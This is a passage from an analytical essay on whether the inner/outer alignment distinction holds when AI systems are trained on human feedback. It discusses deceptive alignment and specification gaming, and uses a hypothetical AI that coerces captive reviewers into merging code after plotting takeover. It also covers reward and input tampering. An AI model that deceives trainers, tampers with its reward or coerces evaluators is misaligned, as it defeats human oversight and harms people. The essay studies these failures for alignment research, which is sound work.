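# Whether the distinction between inner and outer alignment is well defined when the training objective is stochastic human feedback

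## Inner and outer misalignment, and two scenarios that test the distinction

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. Researchers often sort alignment failures into two kinds. In outer misalignment, the designers trained the system towards the wrong target. In inner misalignment, the target was right, but the trained system pursues something else. Sorting failures this way requires knowing what the target was, which is usually easy when the target is a piece of code. But developers also train systems on the judgments of people who approve or reject the outputs, and people make mistakes, disagree with themselves from one day to the next and can come under pressure. This makes the target much less clear, and researchers disagree about whether the two categories still apply.

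### Reward, policy and training distribution

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, rather than from programmers writing it line by line. Programmers choose an adjustable program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. They also choose a measure of success and an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to improve that measure. The measure can be a loss, which counts errors and is reduced by training, or a reward, which counts successes and is increased by training. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the measure, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

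In reinforcement learning the system acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards for what happens there. Its policy, written π, is the rule by which it maps situations to actions. A reward function R takes a situation s, an action a and the situation that follows, and returns a number. One run through the environment gives a sequence of such numbers, and their sum is the return. Chance plays a part in most environments, so training aims at the average over runs:

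expected return of π = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ]

The algorithm estimates this average from the runs that took place. The situations in those runs, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. Deployment, the use of the system after training, can bring situations that were rare or absent in training. This change is called distributional shift. A policy can do well in every situation it met in training and badly in others, and the training process would not distinguish it from a better one.

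### The definitions of 2019

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined the inner and outer alignment problems with the possibility in mind that a trained network might itself be an optimiser. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for parameter settings that score well. The network it finds might, for instance, predict the outcomes of several plans and select one by a criterion of its own. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser and a network of this sort a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below" (the counterpart of "meta").

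The base objective is the criterion by which the training algorithm selects among possible systems; in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the trained network, itself an optimiser, selects among possible outputs. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion the training algorithm found that happened to produce good performance in training.

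This gives a chain from the designers' intended goal to the base objective to the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the designers' goal and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The names reflect that the first gap is between the machine-learning system and the people outside it, while the second is entirely within the system.

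Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with a maze. An agent (a system that acts in an environment) receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. On those mazes, a rule that gave 1 for reaching something red would produce the same rewards. The two rules give different rewards in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. An agent that heads for the blue door there is robustly aligned with the base objective. One that navigates just as skilfully to the red objects is what the paper calls pseudo-aligned, because its objective agreed with the base objective on past data but does not agree with it everywhere.

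Deceptive alignment is a special case of pseudo-alignment in which a system has a model of the base objective and scores well on it during training only as a means to some other end. Its good behaviour is then no evidence that it will keep behaving well once doing so no longer serves that end.

Taken strictly, the 2019 definition of inner alignment is narrow, because it applies only to systems that carry out an internal search. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do it. Whether a system searches depends on its internal workings and may not be clear from its behaviour. For the general case, Hubinger and colleagues use a looser notion, the behavioural objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue, as an ideal observer would infer it from the system's behaviour. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, though an uninteresting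 one. Experimenters can seldom observe a mesa-objective, so in practice they tend to work with the behavioural objective. Later definitions depend instead on whether the feedback in training was good, or on the main cause of the failure.

### Two cases where the reward is a program

The standard example of outer misalignment is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI researchers trained the agent on the video game CoastRunners, in which most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect that goal well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement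 to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. According to OpenAI, this score was higher than any boat could achieve by completing the course in the normal way.

That last fact locates the failure in the training objective. The agent did better on it than a proper racer would have, but the objective was a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted. DeepMind (2020) used the same boat to illustrate specification gaming, which is earning high reward by behaviour the designers did not want, and treated the points as a shaping reward, meaning a bonus for steps on the way to a goal. Such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are based on a "potential". Roughly, each bonus is then the difference in value between two positions, so a boat that returns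 to where it started has gained nothing. The points in CoastRunners did not cancel in this way, so the boat could earn reward by going round in circles.

The usual example of the inner failure is also a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied enough in other respects for the agent to learn skills that carried over to new levels. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. It still dodged the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

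"Move right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards throughout training, just as doors and red things do in the maze, and the agent had learned to move right. The coin still had some effect on its behavior, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went after it far more reliably. They did not change the reward function, which had been correct all along.

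Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. Their formal version requires the agent's path through the new environment to be more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward than if it is an unoptimised device. Neither version requires an internal search, so CoinRun is an inner failure in the behavioural sense. Whether it is one in the strict 2019 sense depends on what happens inside the network.

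Both verdicts are easy to reach because the reward is a program, and anyone who doubts what it would return in a new situation can run it. The score counter in CoastRunners would keep adding points for as long as the boat circled. The reward function in CoinRun would return 10 for reaching a coin in the middle of the level and nothing for reaching the wall at the end. Nobody ran that function on a level with the coin in the middle during training, so the judgment that the agent departed from its objective rests on a reward that played no part in producing the agent. This is uncontroversial because there is no disagreement about what the function would have returned.

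Another experiment in the same paper shows how quickly that agreement can disappear. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. Langosco and colleagues write only that this is goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. The training reward was for reaching objects that were both yellow and lines, so it does not settle whether colour or shape should count when the two separate, and somebody has to decide.

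### The pull-request scenarios

With human feedback there is no program to run, and the decision cannot be put off. In January 2023 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah published a short quiz that shows this. It concerns an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that a human programmer reviews and merges if satisfied.

In Scenario 1, people talk with the system to describe a feature they want, and the system writes a pull request. Human programmers check whether the pull request is useful. If it is, they merge it and the system receives a reward. The programmers judge usefulness correctly every time during training. After deployment, the system builds human farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements (instructions to display text) to the code.

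Scenario 2 has the same training, the same correct judgements and the same plan for human farms. It adds that the system noticed that it was being trained. The system was already planning to take over the world and build the farms, and it wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful. In the 2019 terminology, this is deceptive alignment.

A few months earlier, Shah had asked a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each scenario was an outer failure, an inner failure, or ambiguous. A majority classified Scenario 1 as outer misalignment, and almost everyone classified Scenario 2 as inner misalignment.

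Those answers are inconsistent. Everything true in Scenario 1 is also true in Scenario 2, which only adds information about the same events. If that information makes the failure inner, someone who has heard only Scenario 1 cannot know that the failure is outer, because the system may have been scheming all along. That person should answer "ambiguous" or "inner".

A respondent could treat the answers as bets and say that Scenario 1 is probably outer because scheming of the kind in Scenario 2 is rare. This is coherent, but somebody who is 99 percent sure that Scenario 1 is outer, and certain that Scenario 2 is inner, can give the scheming story a chance of at most 1 percent. Shah guessed that most people in the field would find the story more likely than that, although at least one reader replied that they had reasoned roughly this way, with less extreme odds. A respondent could also appeal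 to the conventions of conversation. People assume that a speaker has told them whatever matters, so they may have concluded that there was no scheming in Scenario 1 because the description doesn't mention any. Shah thought this plausible but bet against it, arguing that descriptions of AI failures routinely leave out how the system reasons because nobody knows.

He suspected that his respondents were using cruder rules of thumb. One is to answer "outer" when a story focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on the trained system's thinking. Most serious failures involve both, so the answer depends mostly on how someone tells the story. Another is to answer "inner" whenever the system deceives people, but whether a system is deceptive is a different distinction, and a different name would make that clearer.

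The poll is weak evidence about the field because it was informal, the group was small, and Shah gave no exact counts. In a footnote, he added that he was much less confident that researchers are confused once they have time to think, since the people in his group changed their minds fairly quickly after further discussion. But although they quickly agreed that their first answers conflicted, finding the right answers requires specifying what the training objective was.

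*Reframing inner alignment* (davidad, 2022) replaces the outer and inner problems with two tasks built around a policy-scoring function, J(π). This function gives every policy a single number based on what the policy does in all situations, including rare ones that training may never sample. Reward Specification is the task of finding a J whose best, or nearly best, policies are desirable. Adequate Policy Learning is the task of finding a policy that is nearly best by that J. The circling boat is a failure of Reward Specification, because a J that counts points ranks circling above racing. The CoinRun agent is a failure of Adequate Policy Learning, because a J that counts coins in every possible level ranks "move right" well below the best policy.

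The first reply to Shah's post used this vocabulary to suggest two possible definitions of J for the system that wrote pull requests. J may have been the expected verdict of human reviewers evaluating pull requests under normal circumstances. The people who trained the system then had a well-defined objective but measured it imperfectly, since they never sampled a situation outside those circumstances. Building a farm full of captive reviewers scores badly on this objective, however often the captives approve. J may instead have been the physical process, including its randomness, in which people encounter what the system does and click Merge. In that case the clicks there count like any others, and the system that built the farm was doing very well at what it was trained to do.

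## The training objective as an idealised human judgement

On the idealised reading, the training objective is what human evaluators would judge under specified normal conditions: nobody puts pressure on them, they know the relevant facts and they have time to think. For the system that writes pull requests, let the verdict be 1 if a reviewer would merge and 0 if not. The score of an output x in a situation s is the expected verdict:

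V(s, x) = E[ verdict on x in s | evaluators H, information I, reflection T, conditions C ]

The policy-scoring function J(π) is then the average of V over the situations π would encounter and the outputs it would produce in them.

Everything after the bar holds by definition, whatever has happened to the actual reviewers, so the calculation does not include the captives' clicks. The farm is therefore an inner alignment failure, because the system departed from a sound objective, as the agent in CoinRun did.

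This definition still works when human feedback is random. If reviewers would merge a pull request nine times in ten, its score is 0.9, which is a fixed number even though each verdict is random. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly models human judges as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, and treats noise separately from systematic error. Averaging more verdicts reduces the noise. In the example, the average of 100 independent verdicts will typically be within about 0.03 of 0.9. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the reviewers share. If they all overlook the same security hole, collecting more reviews only makes the estimate of their mistaken score more precise.

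### What has to be settled before there is a function

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a very similar function in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. He describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would rate most highly on reflection, and notes that a formal version needs formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". H, I, T and C need formal definitions too.

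H could be the programmers who reviewed code during training, all competent programmers, or the people who will use the software. These groups would disagree about many pull requests, so the average judgement depends on who is included and how each opinion is weighted. Someone must also decide what the evaluators judge. Suppose the system built its farm but went on submitting useful code. This policy gets the highest score if V covers only the pull requests, and the fault then lies in the objective. If V covers everything the system does, the policy scores badly and the fault lies in what the system learned.

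To judge a single action, evaluators need to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the best choice, the judge does not have to know where the diamond is, only which box is more likely to contain it given what the AI knows. A judge of whole possible futures, by contrast, might need to know more than humanity has yet learned. Matching the knowledge of a very capable AI would still be hard. Christiano hoped that AI assistants could help people do this, but left open whether they could.

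The amount of reflection can change whether a failure counts as outer or inner. Take a pull request with a well-hidden back door. Reviewers given ten minutes would merge it, but reviewers given a week and a security expert would refuse. If T is ten minutes, a system that submits such code does well by J, so the failure is outer. If T is a week, the same system with the same training does badly by J, so the failure is inner. Developers who train on real verdicts have to use a kind of reflection that people can carry out. The Arbital essay gives week-long interactions with AI systems as an example, but describes whether that leaves people well enough informed as a big open question.

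Normal conditions obviously exclude captivity, but ordinary reviewers also work under the pressure of deadlines. The output x can itself disturb the conditions. Christiano worried that a system trained on approval would find actions that distort people's judgement merely by being seen. The definition then has to exclude some effects of x on the evaluator but not all, since the evaluator's verdict on x is itself an effect of x.

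Philosophers face a similar problem with the view that people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity, indeterminacy and passivity among the view's difficulties. He concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, the view is ill-suited to providing a privileged and authoritative standard of value. A training objective must be definite, even if it doesn't need that authority. If two reasonable ways of informing the reviewers lead to different verdicts, V has two candidate values until somebody chooses one.

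### Scoring behaviour in every situation

davidad's division into Reward Specification and Adequate Policy Learning, which he credits to John Wentworth, does not require J to consist of human verdicts. It does show what a J would have to be like to support an argument for safety. That argument, from December 2022, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any policy that comes within ε of the best possible J is safe.
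2. With probability greater than p, training produces a policy within ε of the best possible J.
3. So, with probability greater than p, training produces a safe policy.

Reward Specification has to establish the first premise, and Adequate Policy Learning has to establish the second. If J covered only the training distribution, the first premise would be false, because the system that built the farms behaved perfectly on that distribution.

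On this view, human feedback is only a finite sample of J, and in Shah's scenarios the sample came from too narrow a range of situations. davidad uses the idea of a mesa-optimiser to explain why this is dangerous. A policy that has learned to understand the world and make plans will probably remain capable in new situations, so it may pursue some other aim effectively instead of failing clumsily.

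His preferred remedy is proof. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a regret bound, which is an upper limit on how far a policy falls short of the best one, and model checking can verify automatically that a formal model never enters a forbidden state. Neither is possible unless J is a well-defined function from policies to numbers, and davidad argues that this requires a formal model of the world. Training a system directly on rewards, with no explicit model of its environment, does not provide one, although neural networks could supply parts of that model.

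This is a high standard for human feedback. A J made of human verdicts would need a world model that included the evaluators and predicted what they would say under conditions C. The developers in Shah's scenarios had no such model, only a feedback record and an informal idea of what it measured. Someone who adopts the idealised reading can reply that an objective may be definite before anyone has formalised it, but then has to explain what makes it definite.

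### Deception, errors in J and the model of the world

Erik Jenner pointed out in the comments under the post that if J covers every situation, it must give a low score to a system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Detecting deceptive alignment, which researchers usually count as an inner problem, would then become part of Reward Specification, along with the other problems they usually group with it.

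davidad replied that J needs no special means of detecting deception. A deceptive policy that is dangerous must do something bad on some trajectory (a complete run of situations and actions), and J can mark it down for that, whether it weights trajectories by probability or looks at the worst case. He also separated defining J from computing it. Working out the score of a particular policy may be extremely hard, but he assigned that difficulty to Adequate Policy Learning.

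This answers Jenner's point as far as definitions go. The system that built the farms has a low J whether or not anyone could have discovered this before deployment. Shah's two scenarios also receive the same score if their systems would behave identically everywhere, since J does not depend on a system's internal reasoning.

Jenner then objected that defining the environment realistically is itself closely related to detecting deception. If the formal world model is good enough for most purposes but differs from reality in ways an AI could notice, a policy could behave well throughout the model, earn an excellent J and destroy the world once deployed. Jenner thought that defining the environment robustly enough to prevent this looked hopelessly intractable, and his own optimism rested on cases that don't require such a definition.

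davidad accepted that this was a vulnerability but thought it manageable, because fitting a predictive model to reality is a more natural task than specifying values. He suggested measuring the mismatch by something like total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model and reality are 1 percent apart, a catastrophe with probability zero in the model has a probability of at most 1 percent in reality. He offered this as the rough shape of a theorem and did not vouch for the details.

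The arithmetic is right if the distance is between distributions over whole trajectories under the policy, but that distance is hard to keep small. Errors can accumulate, so a model that is wrong by one part in 10,000 at each step may provide no guarantee after 10,000 steps. A policy that searches for signs that it is in the real world will also tend to find the places where the model is wrong. davidad proposed to narrow the gap by judging policies against the worst case in a set of models, which helps if reality lies in or near the set.

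Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought it extremely probable that some policies would exploit errors in J, doing bad things that J would rate as fine. davidad agreed that this was true of most possible Js, but said that any such error would be an outer alignment problem. He thought that to succeed, people would have to discover concepts, defined within a formal world model, that reliably pick out at least the worst outcomes.

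That reply keeps the categories distinct, but it does not make the errors rarer. If J consists of human verdicts, Turner's exploits are outputs that would fool the evaluators even under the specified conditions, such as the hidden back door when reviewers have ten minutes. Idealising the conditions further removes some of these exploits from J, and producing them then counts as an inner failure.

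davidad had a further reason for scoring behaviour and ignoring motives. A capable system can do terrible damage by mistake, and he saw no clean way to define incompetence that would exclude fatal mistakes. He imagined a system that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere and then apologises for having forgotten that humans need it. The same behaviour, he argued, fits more than one combination of beliefs and desires. That observation also applies to human evaluators, and there it causes trouble for the idealised reading.

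### Separating what evaluators value from their mistakes

Vladimir Nesov, also commenting on davidad's post, suggested that a sufficiently good model of the world would contain accurate models of people. If J could use such models to predict what any reviewer would click in any situation, the predictions would include the reviewers' mistakes. To work out what the reviewers would judge without mistakes, someone has to divide their behaviour into values and errors.

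Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine this division. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person values. The planner p maps a reward function to a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

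Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, so any behaviour is compatible with any values. The proof uses the planner that outputs π for every reward function.

Imagine a reviewer who merges every short pull request and refuses every long one, useful or not. At least four descriptions fit:

| What the reviewer values | How the reviewer chooses | Error-free verdict: long and useful | Error-free verdict: short and useful |
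|---|---|---|---|
| Short code | Picks the best option by their own values | Refuse | Merge |
| Useful code | Tires of reading and goes by length | Merge | Merge |
| Nothing | Merges short code out of habit | No preference | No preference |
| Long code | Picks the worst option by their own values | Merge | Refuse |

All four descriptions predict the same clicks in every situation, but they differ on what the reviewer would decide if free of error. Watching the reviewer for longer would not show which description is right, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the reviewer's policy.

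Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify a reviewer's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner and the values. A program for the reviewer who values nothing has to specify little more than the behaviour itself, while a program for the tired reviewer also has to specify what counts as useful, which the clicks do not reveal. Reversing the values and the planner together adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.

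The one-line theorem is beyond dispute, but the claims about simplicity are less certain. They depend on a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only qualitative arguments for their conjecture that the explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones.

Their appendix on manipulation considers a case similar to the farm, in which a person follows one policy normally and a different policy after an AI has interfered, for instance through manipulative advertising, drugs or coercive brain surgery. One description compatible with this behaviour is that the person is rational throughout and wants different things after the interference. Another is that the person's values never changed and the AI has overridden them. The captives' clicks on the farm also fit both descriptions. Under the first, the clicks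 are genuine approval of useless print statements, and under the second they are worthless as evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose calling an action an override when it puts people in situations where their behaviour serves their values badly. This definition matches most people's intuition about the farm, but it presupposes a choice of values. They also point out that it has no natural baseline, because an AI that merely fails to make people perfectly rational would count as overriding them. Observing the reviewers therefore does not establish which conditions are normal.

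The theorem is less of a problem for a more modest version of the idealised reading. Suppose that C describes the conditions in factual terms: the reviewer sits at their own desk, has an hour, can see the test results and has received no threats. What the reviewer would click is then a matter of behaviour, which the theorem assumes is already known. V has a definite value, and nobody needs to separate the reviewer's values from their errors. The difficulty returns when the definition requires a judgement "free of bias" or "as the reviewer really would want".

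The modest version also has a drawback, since V includes any mistakes people make even at a desk with an hour to spare. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes "fuzzy tasks" in alignment research that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such a task, a system could earn the expected verdict under good working conditions and still be wrong, which is an outer failure by the modest definition. Calling it an inner failure requires idealising the judgement further, with assumptions that go beyond the evaluators' behaviour.

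### Adding the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann still see a possible way to infer values. People routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and propose finding a minimal set and building it into the inference method.

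*Anchoring vs taste* gives an example of how this could work. An agent watches a film scene before saying how much it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one scenario, a character spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100, and the agent then offers £1 or £3 respectively. In another, the scene reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and the agent offers £1 without nuts or £3 with them. The pattern of offers is the same, but most people would call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a taste. To distinguish the two, *Anchoring vs taste* adds a model of which facts are relevant to the choice, which includes the nuts but not the wheel, and assumes that variables missing from the model are irrelevant to the agent's values. That assumption could be wrong for some agents, but it is explicit and open to dispute.

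Other assumptions draw on different evidence. *Normative assumptions* discusses treating people's stated regrets as accurate, so that a reviewer who says "I should have read that one properly" counts as having made a mistake. Knowledge of the brain might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet and may want either to win the money or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. In the first case, her internal algorithm calls when it estimates that she will probably win, and in the second, when it estimates that she will probably lose. Reading the algorithm would show which she wants if its variables mean what their names suggest, but the variables in a human brain have no labels.

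Research on inverse reinforcement learning shows how much depends on the assumptions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often but not always. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for what choice frequencies reveal on this kind of model:

log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Here Q is the long-term value to a person of taking an action in a situation. If a reviewer merges a certain kind of pull request 90 percent of the time, merging is worth about 2.2 units more to them than refusing. We can infer only this difference from the frequencies, and need further restrictions to identify the underlying rewards and beliefs. Economists and machine-learning researchers add different restrictions because they have different goals.

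*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar result for a person who is still learning what to do. If one knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy eventually vanishes, one can in general infer only the preferred action in each situation. Assuming noisy rationality allows one to bound the error in the inferred rewards, but perfect noisy rationality requires people to estimate the value of their options perfectly, which the paper notes is unrealistic. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far a person can depart from each standard model before the inference goes wrong. Developers can use such results to check how sensitive an objective is to its assumptions, but not to decide which values to attribute to people whose behaviour fits more than one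 set of values.

Asking the evaluators to choose the assumptions does not end the regress. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people disagree about which choices in a decision puzzle are rational. Some participants changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other side, and the order of questions can affect the values people report. A reviewer's reflective verdict may therefore depend on who explains the case and in what order, so the definition would have to specify both.

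A developer can still state an idealisation and use it. If the developer writes down H, I, T, C and any normative assumptions before training, V has definite values, even if nobody can compute them all, and the boundary between inner and outer failure is definite too. But the boundary reflects the developer's choices as well as facts about the reviewers, so someone who makes those choices only after a failure can often choose whether to classify it as inner or outer.

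### Judgements about very different environments

Even a careful definition of the training objective may not determine the reward in a very different environment. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo thinks it makes sense to ask what the original reward function would return in a new environment if that environment is fairly similar to the old one, or if the reward function is fairly general, as one based on human evaluations can be. But the failures he worries about most involve systems that remain competent in environments very different from those they trained in. In those environments, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, even for human evaluators, which makes it harder to distinguish a badly specified reward from a badly generalised goal.

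Suppose that in ten years only AI systems read and maintain the codebase. Today's reviewers reject code that a person cannot follow. The objective could be the verdict of these reviewers, who would still reject such code. It could also be their verdict after someone had explained how the new codebase works, or the verdict of people who had worked alongside it for years and no longer expected to read it. In each case the evaluators are free, informed and unhurried. These verdicts agree on every pull request in the feedback record, because during training every useful change was also one that people could read. A system that writes efficient but unreadable code may therefore be an inner failure under one extension of the objective and no failure under another.

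## The training objective as the feedback that people actually give

On the physical reading, it does not matter what reviewers would think under better conditions. The training objective is the feedback that the actual process would emit, with the reviewers in whatever state the system has put them. If every merge yields a reward of 1, the policy-scoring function for the system that writes pull requests is:

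J(π) = E[ number of rewards the process emits | the system follows π ]

This equals the probability of a merge, summed over every occasion on which someone could merge. The idealised score was conditioned on the evaluators and their working conditions as well as the policy, whereas this one is conditioned only on the policy, and the evaluators are part of the world the policy acts on.

Suppose the system earns 9 rewards a day by submitting ten useful pull requests to reviewers who are free to refuse, and who merge nine of them. If it instead built a farm of 1,000 captives who each merged 100 pull requests a day, it would earn 100,000. Building the farm is therefore a far better policy under this J. The objective is at fault, so this is a failure of outer alignment.

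### What people rewarded and what they would have rewarded

"The feedback that people actually give" can refer to the feedback record, the finite list of rewards given during training. It can also refer to the disposition of the feedback process, meaning the rewards it would give for each thing the system might do, whether or not the system ever does it. Reviewers may be disposed to merge a change at gunpoint even if nobody ever threatens them, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

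| What the system does | Feedback record | Disposition of the process | Idealised reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits useful code to free reviewers | Reward | High score | High score |
| Submits useless print statements to free reviewers | No reward, or no entry if it never tried | Low score | Low score |
| Forces captives to merge useless print statements | No entry | High score | Low score |

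The record contains everything that the reviewers contributed to the trained system. Given the same record, starting parameters and random choices, the training algorithm would have produced the same system even if the reviewers would rather die than merge under threat. But the record contains no score for an act that nobody tried. "Reward useful code", "reward anything that gets merged" and "reward useful code until 2030 and reward print statements afterwards" all fit it perfectly.

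Anyone who says that the farm does well by the training objective must therefore appeal to how the feedback process is disposed to respond, and describe that process in more detail than Shah's scenarios do. If the developers stopped issuing rewards at deployment, the captives' clicks produce no reward, unless we score the farm by the process as it stood during training. If the developers would have noticed the coercion and deleted the rewards, the farm scores low under a process that includes the developers.

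It also matters which step in the feedback process counts as the reward. A reviewer clicks Merge, a server registers the click, a program writes a number to memory, and the training algorithm reads the number. A system that overwrites the number gets no reward if the reward is the click, but if the reward is the number, it can get it this way without holding any reviewers captive.

So the physical reading also depends on somebody's choices. These are easier than the choices behind an idealised judgement, because they concern parts of a machine and an organisation that people can inspect, and nobody has to separate the reviewers' values from their mistakes. But while the candidate definitions are equivalent for ordinary pull requests, they differ on acts that interfere with the process, which are the acts in dispute.

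### Routes from an act to a reward

Tampering means raising reward by changing the process that issues it, including the people who give it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse when an agent has a reason to tamper. These diagrams show an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and other variables as circles. A solid arrow from one to another means that the first can influence the second. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable to gain reward only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward.

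Designers usually have one path in mind:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

The agent acts (A₁), the action changes the state of the world (S₂), and the new state brings a reward (R₂). For the system that writes pull requests, the path runs through the code: it submits a useful change, the software improves and the reviewer rewards it. But the reward also depends on the reward function in force at the time, which the diagram represents by a further variable, Θ₂. If the agent can influence that too, there is a second path:

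A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

When the reviewers are human, Θ₂ is roughly their disposition to merge. A system that threatens them changes this disposition, and can do so without improving the software.

A system could also corrupt what the evaluator sees, for example by faking test results, so that reviewers apply their usual standards to false information. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, and distinguish both kinds of tampering from gaming a reward function that is simply wrong. The boat in CoastRunners found behaviour that the score counter had always rewarded too highly. It did not alter the counter or feed it false information about which targets it had hit.

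The diagrams can rule out a reason to tamper but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. For instance, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state gains nothing by changing it.

A small simulated world shows how tampering can pay. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives at each step:

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

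The designers want diamonds, so they intend the reward values to be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the program wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks on to the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares each switch one of the values between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement-learning agent does best by setting both values to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

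Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which uses the values currently in force, from the intended reward, which uses the values the designers want. These correspond closely to the physical and idealised readings. The agent that collects everything follows the best possible policy under the observed reward, but it loses intended reward for every rock it collects.

The paper's definition of tampering uses both readings. Designers assume that certain conditions will hold, and hope that the reward function will then come to match the intended one. In the simulated world, the conditions are that the agent does not avoid the user or step on the switches. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail. The paper notes that tampering cannot be identified from a standard description of an environment, which lists states, actions and rewards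 but does not mark any part of the world as the reward function. Someone using only the physical reading could therefore say that the farm earns a lot of reward, but not that it earns the reward improperly.

Input tampering raises the same issue. If an agent holds a picture up to its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so in one sense the camera's relation to the world has not changed. Holding up the picture counts as tampering only because the designers wanted the camera to provide information about particular things, such as where the diamonds are.

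Some of the paper's remedies change which reward function the agent uses to rate its plans. The agent can use its current function instead of the one that will be in force after the plan has changed it. This removes the incentive to flip the switches, but it can create an incentive to avoid the user if the agent foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user and, in the example, ends up collecting diamonds.

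Another remedy is to rate plans by the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. For pull requests, this means using the verdict reviewers would give if the system had only ever submitted code and otherwise left them alone. The farm then gets a low score, without anyone having to separate the reviewers' values from their mistakes. But someone must choose the harmless policy, and a hidden back door that free reviewers would overlook still gets a high score.

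### Whether an agent could tell the task from the signal

So far the designers have known which reward they intended, but an agent that learns its goal from rewards has to infer it. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the AI researcher Michael Cohen illustrates the difficulty with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right, so nobody has to specify human values. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the result goes to an agent that learns how its actions affect the number and tries to raise it.

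The agent could explain its rewards in two ways. They might track the number on the box, or they might track the number that arrives from the camera. While nobody interferes with the camera, the two explanations predict the same rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would end up acting on the second. Their argument has six assumptions:

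1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands what it could gain and lose by learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward tracks the signal.
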